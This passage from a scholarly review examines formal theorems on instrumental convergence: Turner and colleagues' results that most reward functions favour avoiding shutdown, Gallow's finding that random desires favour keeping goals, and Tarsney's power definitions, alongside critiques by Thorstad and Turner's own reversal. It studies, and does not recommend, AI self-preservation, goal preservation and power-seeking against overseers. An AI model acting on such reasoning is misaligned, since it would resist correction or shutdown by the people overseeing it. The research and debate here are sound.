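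Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Waser and Hall that their own model also allows for trade, but only while trade yields more than force. They think it reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity. But a machine that could freely rearrange the region where humans live, and had no preferences about that region, would take whatever it found useful there. This answers the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent cooperative. It is less informative about how long machines and humans would remain roughly equal in power, and some people who expect AI to advance gradually think that systems could have good reason to compromise with humans for a long time.

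Waser's critics also have to consider whether cooperation could outlast the balance of power that made it attractive. Law might sustain it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about what AI systems value than about whether they obey the law and respect property. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare his idea to retirement, where the young could join together and take the savings of the old but don't. They doubt the comparison would hold once humans had negligible power, and argue that enforcing the rules would itself require AI systems with reliable values.

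A system might also bind itself while it still needs partners. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) likewise argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI system might have an instrumental reason to alter its utility function to cooperate and bargain better. If its partners could verify the change, they could safely make agreements that they would otherwise have to refuse. The system would then keep its word even when it was strong enough to break it, because keeping its word would be one of its final goals. This is probably the best case for Waser's attractor, but such a system has a reason to bind itself only to those whose cooperation it needs, and humans would have to be among them when it does so.

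## Theorems about most reward functions

Waser's claim that cooperation serves many goals has the same gap as Omohundro's claim about resources, because neither explains how to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proposed a way to do it. The paper describes an environment without specifying what the agent wants, then works out which actions would be best under each goal the agent might have. One of the co-authors was Rohin Shah, who had used the twitching robot to argue that expected-utility maximisation alone predicts nothing.

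### Rewards, discounting and power

Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action will take the agent from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. The agent always knows which state it is in.

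A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent collects R(*s*) at every step it spends in state *s*. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward by γ for each step it has to wait, so if γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now. A policy here depends only on the state the agent is in, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards:

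R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …

Here *s*₀ is the state the agent starts in, *s*₁ is the next one, and so on. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. An agent that follows such a policy maximises expected utility, where its utility function adds up rewards for states.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V(*s*, R, γ) be the value of an optimal policy that starts in state *s*, and let E be the average over reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is. Then

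POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(*s*, R, γ) − R(*s*)]

The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into something like a reward per step and keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward, including the reward for being shut down, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that is shut down stays in that state forever and collects its reward, which is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. Now take a state in which the agent can either remain forever or move to one other state and remain there. The agent will choose the state with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the starting state has a power of 2/3.

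These figures depend on how probable each reward function is. If the agent is certain to have a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, no state has more power than shutdown. The claim that shutdown leaves an agent with little power therefore requires a way of counting goals that doesn't depend on a single guess about which goals are likely.

### Counting by permutation

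Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions its orbit, and ask which action is best for most of them.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three final states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and nothing else matters. There are six ways to assign them:

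| Killed by the ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, or two thirds. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because the highest is equally likely to be assigned to each final state and two of the three states are on the right. With 99 final states on the right and one on the left, going right would be best in 99% of cases.

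The theorems define "most" precisely. *f* ≥most *g* means that for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make *f* greater than *g* as make *f* less than *g*. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an equal split is enough and permutations that make *f* and *g* equal don't count. But it doesn't require assumptions about how common each goal is, because the inequality holds separately within every orbit, the set of permutations of a given reward function. Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, for cases where the agent's reward function is unknown.

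### What the theorems say

Turner and colleagues describe each policy available to an agent by a list of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. F(*s*) is the set of all such lists for an agent that starts in state *s*. F(*s*) contains a *copy* of F(*s*′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(*s*′) into one in F(*s*). In this sense, an agent in *s* can do everything that an agent in *s*′ can do, but in different states.

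The theorem about power is that if F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′), then for every discount rate

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ)

The theorem about behaviour compares two actions, *a* and *a*′, in the same state. Suppose that the options open to the agent after *a* contain a copy of those open to it after *a*′. Suppose also that the agent can't get to the places that either action leads to without first taking one of the two. Let P(*s*, *a*, γ) be the probability that *a* is optimal in state *s*. Then for every discount rate

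P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P(*s*, *a*′, γ)

The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes *a*′ strictly better than *a*, exchanging the rewards of the states that *a*′ leads to with those of their copies gives a reward function that makes *a* better. This swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour *a* as favour *a*′.

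Both theorems need an exact copy, which is hard to find in practice. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a further result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to a γ of 1. For such an agent only the final pattern of behaviour matters, and the route to it makes no difference. Let *x* be any state in which the agent could remain forever, and suppose there is at least one other such state it could reach. Then

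P(ending up elsewhere) ≥most P(ending up in *x*)

If there are two or more others, the reverse inequality fails, so the result isn't just an equal split.

Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown by modelling it as a state the agent can't leave, so every policy that ends up elsewhere has to avoid it. Since most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere, they make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive but only one by running straight into the ghost.

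The inequality holds for every state in which the agent could remain, not just shutdown. Most reward functions also give a robot no reason to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. The robot may still cross the centre on its way somewhere else, but it can't leave shutdown.

The restriction to long-run averages also matters. Suppose Pac-Man has to pass through a corridor to reach the fruit, and the four states (ghost, corridor, cherry and apple) have rewards of 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order. If γ is 0.95, the corridor is the better choice in 16 of the 24 arrangements, which is again two thirds. If γ is 0.5, the reward in the corridor counts for as much as everything that follows it, so the corridor is better in only 10 arrangements, and in the other 14 Pac-Man does best by letting the ghost kill him.

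### When power is a detour

Turner and colleagues show that the definition of power, which measures how well an agent can do, does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals for which a state is very useful can raise its power even when another state is slightly better for most goals.

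A reader of an early draft made a similar point with a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has four positions, and the car can stay or drive on at each one except the last. For a patient agent with random rewards between 0 and 1, the first position has a power of 4/5, because the car can reach all four positions from there, and the second has a power of 3/4. Staying at the first position preserves the most power, but it is best only if that position has the highest reward, which is true in a quarter of arrangements. In the rest, the car does better to drive on, even though it permanently loses options.

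The reader complained that the draft gave no reasonably simple description of the environments in which its main claim holds. The published theorems state their conditions, but someone must still check whether a given environment meets them. Turner and colleagues suggest that many environments do, for example because a building has several similar rooms, and that choices with irreversible consequences are fairly common.

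### What they proved and what they conjectured

The theorems are about optimal policies in finite, fully observable Markov decision processes. In that setting, they support precise versions of two of Omohundro's ideas, that keeping options open is usually useful and that being shut down usually harms one's goal. They don't prove that optimal policies gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount rate γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents present. But the theorems treat other agents as part of the environment, and Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower those agents.

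Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved results about resources, but they did not show how many goals those results apply to. Turner and colleagues proved results that hold for most goals, but not about resources. Neither paper therefore proves that most goals give an agent a reason to take resources from others.

Turner and colleagues also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. In real tasks, the agent usually can't observe everything, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also count every permutation equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others and usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues answer that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, but the theorems don't measure how hard this is.

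### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and the two kinds of fruit. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a rearrangement of its setting that turns every choice of A into a choice of B. If there are *n* such rearrangements for each case, and they all lead to different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A within every orbit. For Pac-Man, *n* is 2, since one can swap the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's.

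Any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes is retargetable in this sense, whether it picks the outcome with the highest reward or the one with the lowest. In the table above, an agent that minimized reward would also go right in four of the six cases, because the 0 is on the right in four of them. Another of their examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable.

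The result bears on Omohundro's appeal to decision theory because its derivation doesn't need the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It also covers an agent that minimises its utility, even though minimising utility violates everything he hoped AI systems would learn from the theory of rational choice. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and from the freedom to rearrange the setting.

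The result also depends heavily on *what* one rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and has five first moves (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the rewards belong to the moves, down has the highest reward in only one arrangement out of five, so most arrangements lead to death. Most arrangements lead the player to go down and survive if the rewards belong instead to the situations it ends up in. Both counts are correct, so anyone predicting how AI systems will behave needs a reason to use the count over final situations. The best reason is that people want systems they can direct towards different results.

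Turner and Tadepalli think that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't learn to leave the first room of the game, so no change in the rewards can make it end up elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make it leave to get the sword. On this view, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn plans complicated enough to keep themselves running, not because such plans would have been useless to them.

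The claim that capability brings retargetability is plausible, but Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation. They also note that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. To connect the two for an advanced system, they suppose that training it on different rewards would give it different internal goals, an assumption they also call speculation.

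### From reward functions to trained systems

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to make that connection more exact. They consider all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set, and assume the agent has learned one of them at random. Suppose a robot never encountered an off switch in training. Its training rewards don't determine how much it values being off, so we can rearrange the values of the states it has never seen, and every resulting goal fits its training equally well. The counting argument then suggests that in a new situation with an off switch, the robot will probably avoid the switch.

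Turner objected that training doesn't pick goals uniformly at random, at least for the large language models he was most interested in. Krakovna and Kramar granted that their assumption is strong and may fail, but said they had standard reinforcement learning in mind, not language models. A network's architecture and training method may favour some of the compatible goals over others, and the theorems don't determine which.

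By then Turner had begun to doubt the whole approach, though he had once expected much of it. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. He also estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

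Another researcher had already told him in an online discussion that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The critic argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be absurdly complicated and would take infinite computing power to find. The critic also distinguished intelligence from the brute-force search that produces such a policy, and said that one can know a lot about a strong StarCraft program without knowing anything about optimal play. Finally, the critic thought that neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan, in which case training on almost any reward function would produce no convergent instrumental goals.

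Turner initially replied that studying idealized cases helps us understand real ones, as it does in physics. He added that a system needn't be perfect to see the advantage of staying on. For most goals, even a human can think of a better plan than dying, so a more capable system should be able to as well. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about computing power, but it doesn't address the worry about what networks learn, because it assumes that the system is looking for plans that score well on its reward function.

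Turner later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that ignoring the criticism had made his work much less useful. His main reason is that a reward in training changes the network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done. The finished network need not have reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits need not care only about biscuits. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function therefore need not describe a network trained on that function. Turner thinks his first paper on the theorems badly conflates the two, and that the second does so less. The second has a footnote warning readers about this.

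In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues that there is too little evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk without somebody directing them towards large-scale tasks. He has also said that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving the theorems because he thought reinforcement learning produced agents that maximise reward. He still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans according to an internal utility function.

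He still expects AI systems to seek power. He argued more recently that many tasks involve gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce systems for gaining it, and there is a decent chance that some systems will come to value it for its own sake. This argument is about what training reinforces and doesn't depend on a theorem about most goals.

Turner no longer infers that a trained system will have the reward function somebody wrote down as its goal. This change does not affect the proofs. Omohundro's argument depends on the same inference when it moves from what would serve most goals to what real systems will do.

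### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad concludes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. He concentrates on the version by Turner and colleagues because most later theorems build on it.

He begins with what he calls premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think that many AI systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown. That could explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why a system would try. The technical meaning of "power" doesn't explain this either. An agent has more power in this sense when it is better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save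 the whales.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers catastrophe directly from the theorems, and it applies most strongly to the conjecture about resources. It weakens Omohundro's thesis less, because avoiding shutdown is itself one of the drives. A system could be dangerous because it resists being switched off, even if it has no plan to take over the world.

Thorstad next objects that engineers could easily remove the threat the theorems describe. They could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the Pac-Man example, replacing the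 ghost with a Dreamland of 98 states would make going left best in 98% of arrangements, up from a third.

Defenders of the theorems can accept this conclusion, but then the danger is easy to solve. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with that answer but thinks it means abandoning the counting argument. If 98 similar states deserve no more weight than one, we can infer little about how many agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

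The Dreamland solution is less safe than it sounds. An agent that values the states in Dreamland needs a working computer to reach them, so it has a reason to protect the computer. The model leaves this out by assuming that nothing can end Dreamland. A defender could also count outcomes differently. In part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to the items the player is carrying rather than to each screen, and counted that way, all the sheep would amount to one outcome. But someone has to decide which differences between states matter, and that requires some idea of what agents are likely to value. The same problem affects the thousands of outcomes open to a living Pac-Man, many of which may differ only in details that no designer would care about.

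Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are little evidence of which goal an agent has. An agent acts on its own reward function, and its decisions aren't affected by whether other arrangements of the same numbers would make a different option best. The count could matter only if the agent might easily have had one of those other arrangements. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 permutations of these numbers. But he was never 75% likely to become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make it any likelier. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligent system with a reasonable ability to learn about morality, trained on imperfect but decent data, could reliably prefer shutdown to harming humanity.

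This objection is right that the proportion of permutations favouring an action is not the probability that a real system will take it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this when they noted that some reward functions are more likely than others. However, Thorstad's optimism about moral learning is also a prediction about trained systems, so counting permutations cannot settle whether he is right either. Turner's dissertation contains the reply that a system may know what people want and still not act on it if it has a different goal.

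How much weight to give the count may depend on what a system has encountered in training. If its developers have trained it on thousands of varied cases in which it should let an operator switch it off, it has information about shutdown that a random permutation does not reflect, and Thorstad's comparison with an ordinary upbringing is apt. If it encounters a means of avoiding shutdown unlike anything in its training, Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is easier to defend, because there is less evidence about which of the compatible goals it has learned.

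## Theorems about randomly chosen desires

When there is little evidence about what a system wants, one can treat its goals as randomly drawn and ask what it would probably do. Turner and colleagues did roughly this for agents that collect rewards in a Markov decision process. Two philosophers have since tried it with the more general tools of decision theory, which doesn't require goals to be rewards collected step by step.

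### Useful things and things worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow begins *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) with an inference in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence. Bostrom reasons from the claim that resources would help with many goals to the conclusion that many agents will probably pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some items on Bostrom's list but rejects the inference. He says a billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail.

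Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get money and technology so easily that it would always do so. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This is right about drawbacks such as time away from a favourite activity, but less convincing about the risk of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

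### How Gallow samples desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A *world* is a way things might turn out, as far as Sia can tell. Sia's desires are a utility function over worlds, which gives each world a number for how well it satisfies them. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Gallow then spreads our probabilities over all the desires Sia could have. He counts Sia's desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

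- On average, we expect each world to satisfy Sia to the same degree.
- Sia is as likely to like a world more than this average by some amount as to like it less by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

For some results, he also assumes that the number for every world comes from the same bell curve.

Gallow tests a weak sense of convergence, in which an act is convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from a menu of *n* acts. An act that Sia has a 30% chance of choosing from a menu of four is therefore convergent, although Sia will probably choose something else. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either.

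The results also depend on how much detail a world contains. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, each world includes the choice Sia made, so two acts can't lead to the same world as they can in a small-world decision. He thinks grand worlds suit the question better because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what results. For instance, if Sia loves calculating the digits of π, it may not want to stop calculating to turn humanity into computers.

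For any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make it the single best one. This is because desires can reward exactly that act, just as the twitching robot's utility function over histories rewarded exactly what it did. So we can't rule out any act for Sia, and the drives can only be more or less probable.

### What random desires favour

Gallow first proves that randomly sampled desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. Desires therefore show no convergence when an agent has only two acts to choose from, but a bias can appear when it has three or more.

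Suppose Sia has three buttons. A leads for certain to one world, B leads for certain to another, and C tosses a fair coin between two further worlds. The expected utility of C is the average of two random numbers, and averages are less often extreme than single numbers. C beats A half the time and beats B half the time. But if all the numbers come from the same bell curve, C is the best of the three only about 30% of the time, compared with 35% for A and 35% for B. (It is also less often the worst.)

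If C instead spread its chances evenly over a hundred worlds, it would be best about 25% of the time. This is close to the minimum, because Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/4 for three acts.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it might lead to, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for A and B, about 0.71 for the coin toss, and 0.1 for the hundred worlds. Sia is more likely to choose an act with a higher result. This bias towards predictable acts doesn't match anything on Bostrom's list, and it may make Sia less likely to choose cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't easily foresee what it would choose once it was more intelligent.

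Another bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Say there are a hundred prizes, one a day, and Sia can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia wants it more than the other 99, so Sia waits on the first day with 99% probability. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should settle on a whole plan and stick to it, or should predict its own later choices and plan around them. Gallow finds this bias on both views, though for different reasons.

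Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b* later, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Sia may care about whether its desires change, so "*a* with new desires" and "*a* with old desires" are different worlds. If Sia changes its desires, it gets "*a* with new desires"; if it keeps them, it gets whichever it prefers of "*a* with old desires" and "*b* with old desires". With numbers from the same bell curve, each of these three worlds is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

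Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that he recovers, and it is the one that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.

### What Gallow does not recover

The other items are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Gallow argues that for most of them, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, hoarding resources first would just delay the milk. He doesn't show that random desires count against these items in general.

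Survival is the most surprising omission, because Sia is biased towards having more choices, and an agent that no longer exists has none. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can leave safely before each pull of the trigger. Suppose it can pull the trigger at most twice, and each pull has a one-in-six chance of killing it. There are five possible worlds: Sia leaves at once, dies on the first pull, leaves after surviving the first, dies on the second, or survives both. With numbers from the same bell curve, leaving at once is best for only about 36% of desires, so Sia will probably pull the trigger. Playing gives it more possible endings to choose among, and random desires are as likely to favour a world in which it dies as one in which it lives.

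The game is unusual because the safe option ends all further choice. If being shut down ended Sia's choices and staying on left it with a hundred more, the same bias would favor its survival, and this seems closer to the situation of Omohundro's robot. Gallow accepts that his biases can overlap with survival or power in particular decisions. But he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligent agent might face, so he can't say how often this overlap would occur.

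In the online discussion of Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, one commenter expected most random desires to favour gaining technology and resources early, because these would give Sia more control over the world later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. If an early step leaves more choices for later, more plans begin with it, but those plans are also somewhat less predictable. He had no idea which bias was stronger. He was confident only that a Sia that chooses a whole plan at the start is equally likely to prefer either of two plans.

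The commenter answered that comparing single plans is the wrong test. Suppose Sia has ten plans that leave equally little to chance, and nine of them begin by improving its technology. Each of the nine is as likely to lose to the tenth as to beat it, but there is a nine in ten chance that the best of the ten plans begins by improving technology.

The commenter also suggested an example without either bias. Sia knows exactly what each action will do, and it has the same number of actions available whether or not it improves its technology. Better technology only lets each later action change some feature of the world by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The commenter expected that Sia would prefer the improvement under most random desires.

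Under Gallow's assumptions, being able to make bigger changes wouldn't help Sia. If every plan leads to its own world, and Sia's attitude to each world is independent of its attitude to the others, then one first step has an advantage over another only if more plans follow it, and the same number of plans follow every first step. Being able to make bigger changes does help if Sia tends to like similar worlds to a similar degree, because small changes would then lead only to worlds it likes about equally. Most people's desires are like that, and an AI system's may be too, but this is an assumption about what the system wants.

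### Decision trees and unknown goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is right about instrumental convergence without assuming rewards or any particular environment. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The tree branches on the agent's choices at some points and on chance at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes.

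A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, possibly by tossing a coin. Together, the tree and the strategy determine a lottery over the final outcomes. The agent can therefore bring about a set of lotteries from each position in the tree, and a maximiser moves to the position whose set contains the lottery it likes best. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that exploitation turns agents into maximisers, but he assumes maximisation as the standard account of instrumental rationality. That account does not restrict how an agent ranks outcomes.

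A random agent in his model has a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. To express ignorance of its goals, he puts three conditions on the probabilities of these functions:

- They are *symmetric*. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function, because we have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another.
- They are *regular*. No region of possible utility functions has a probability of zero, because we can't rule out any goals in advance.
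- They are *almost surely non-uniform*. The agent has no chance of valuing every outcome equally, because it would then have no goals and would hardly count as an agent.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, because he thinks ignorance alone doesn't justify that assumption. His results have to hold for every set of probabilities that meets the three conditions.

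He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions, based on how a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses the higher one with probability 1.

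### Four definitions of power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He makes "wide range" precise in four ways:

| Type of power | X gives more power than Y if, from X, the agent can bring about | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery available from Y, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery available from Y, and every lottery close enough to one of those | Absolute |
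| Permuted Inclusion | A copy of Y's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and at least one more | Weak only |
| Permuted Interiority | A copy of Y's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and every lottery close enough to one of those | Strict |

Suppose a robot at Y can only toss a fair coin to decide between chess and checkers, while a robot at X can either toss the coin or choose chess. A robot that prefers chess is better off at X. One that prefers checkers will toss the coin in either place, so it is indifferent between X and Y. If half the robots prefer each game, and those that prefer checkers choose between X and Y at random, three quarters of all the robots will choose X.

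In the general proof for Inclusion, as in the two-line proof about resources, no agent does worse at X. To show that some agents do better, Tarsney takes a lottery available only from X and uses a standard result in geometry to prove that some utility function ranks it above everything available from Y. Any similar enough utility function does too, and by regularity, this group of functions has a probability above zero. Some random agents therefore prefer X, and none prefer Y.

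Under Interiority, *every* random agent prefers X to Y, because whichever of Y's lotteries it likes best, X lets it shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney thinks extra money, energy or computing power might have this effect, since they can help with almost anything.

Permuted Inclusion is weaker because the extra lottery may not change any agent's choice. Suppose Y gives a 1/2 chance of chess, 1/3 of checkers and 1/6 of no game. At X, the agent can choose between two lotteries. One gives a 1/3 chance of chess, 1/2 of checkers and 1/6 of no game, which is Y's lottery with chess and checkers swapped. The other shifts more of the chance from chess to checkers, giving 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer chess still choose Y, and agents that prefer checkers would choose X even without the second lottery, so the agents divide equally between X and Y.

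Tarsney argues that these definitions cover some of the familiar drives. An agent that survives could do nothing and get roughly the outcome its destruction would have produced, so survival keeps that outcome available and usually adds others. Free information also leaves every earlier option open, since the agent can ignore what it learns. He considers the case for resources more tenuous, because the claim that they help with *any* goal requires a good deal of idealisation.

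Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. In his view, power gained without giving anything up is instrumentally valuable only in the sense that birthday candles gained the same way are. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but points out that they also show when an agent will make sacrifices for power. The robot that cares only about chess gets a utility of 0.5 from the coin toss and 1 from being able to choose. It would therefore accept any risk below 50% of ending up with no game to reach X. Under Interiority, every random agent would accept at least a small risk.

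### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney concedes that few real choices meet the conditions for Inclusion or Interiority, because nearly every action closes off something. Tarsney also proves that no broader measure can rank every position and be even weakly convergent. This applies, for example, to a measure that takes each possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, and averages the results.

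Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of control. It can exclude one outcome and leave the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, or it can favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2 while the others have 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get:

| Agent | Excludes one outcome | Favours one outcome |
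|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to exclude the one bad outcome, but one that is hard to please wants to favour the one good outcome. If we don't know which outcome is the exception, the probability distribution over utility functions is symmetric in both cases. Adding a tiny chance of every other utility function makes the distribution regular and hardly changes the prediction. So we can't say which kind of control a random agent will probably choose until we know how many agents are easy to please.

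The problem disappears for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then get a utility of 1, the maximum. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about systems with a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already very good or trying has serious downsides. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

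Even absolute power in this sense doesn't require anyone else to lose power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the proof to future work.

### Why they reach different verdicts

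Gallow calls the convergence thesis "mostly false", whereas Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in it. Their theorems don't conflict, and both show that agents with randomly chosen desires often favour acts that leave them more options. Their verdicts differ mainly because they count different things as outcomes.

In his argument about survival, Tarsney assumes that being switched off leads to the same outcomes as staying on and doing nothing. In a grand-world decision these are different worlds, and Sia may like one and hate the other, so staying on doesn't give it every outcome that being off would. More generally, two acts in a grand-world decision never share an outcome, so neither Inclusion nor Interiority can rank them. On a strict reading of its definition, Permuted Interiority can't either, because neither act gives any chance of the other's outcomes. That leaves Permuted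 Inclusion, which is only weakly convergent. Gallow gets a definite bias towards having more choices because he assumes more about how likely different desires are.

Tarsney notes that an agent might have preferences about its own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. No goal would then be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so agents might still choose the option that gives them more power more than half the time.

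The better way of describing outcomes depends on the system. Tarsney's description suits the chess robot, which cares only about games and so has no reason to distinguish being off from being idle. Gallow's suits a system trained to value letting its operator switch it off.

### Whether ignorance can supply the probabilities

Gallow and Tarsney both treat alternatives alike when they know of no reason to favour one. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and a long-standing objection is that the answer depends on how one divides the alternatives.

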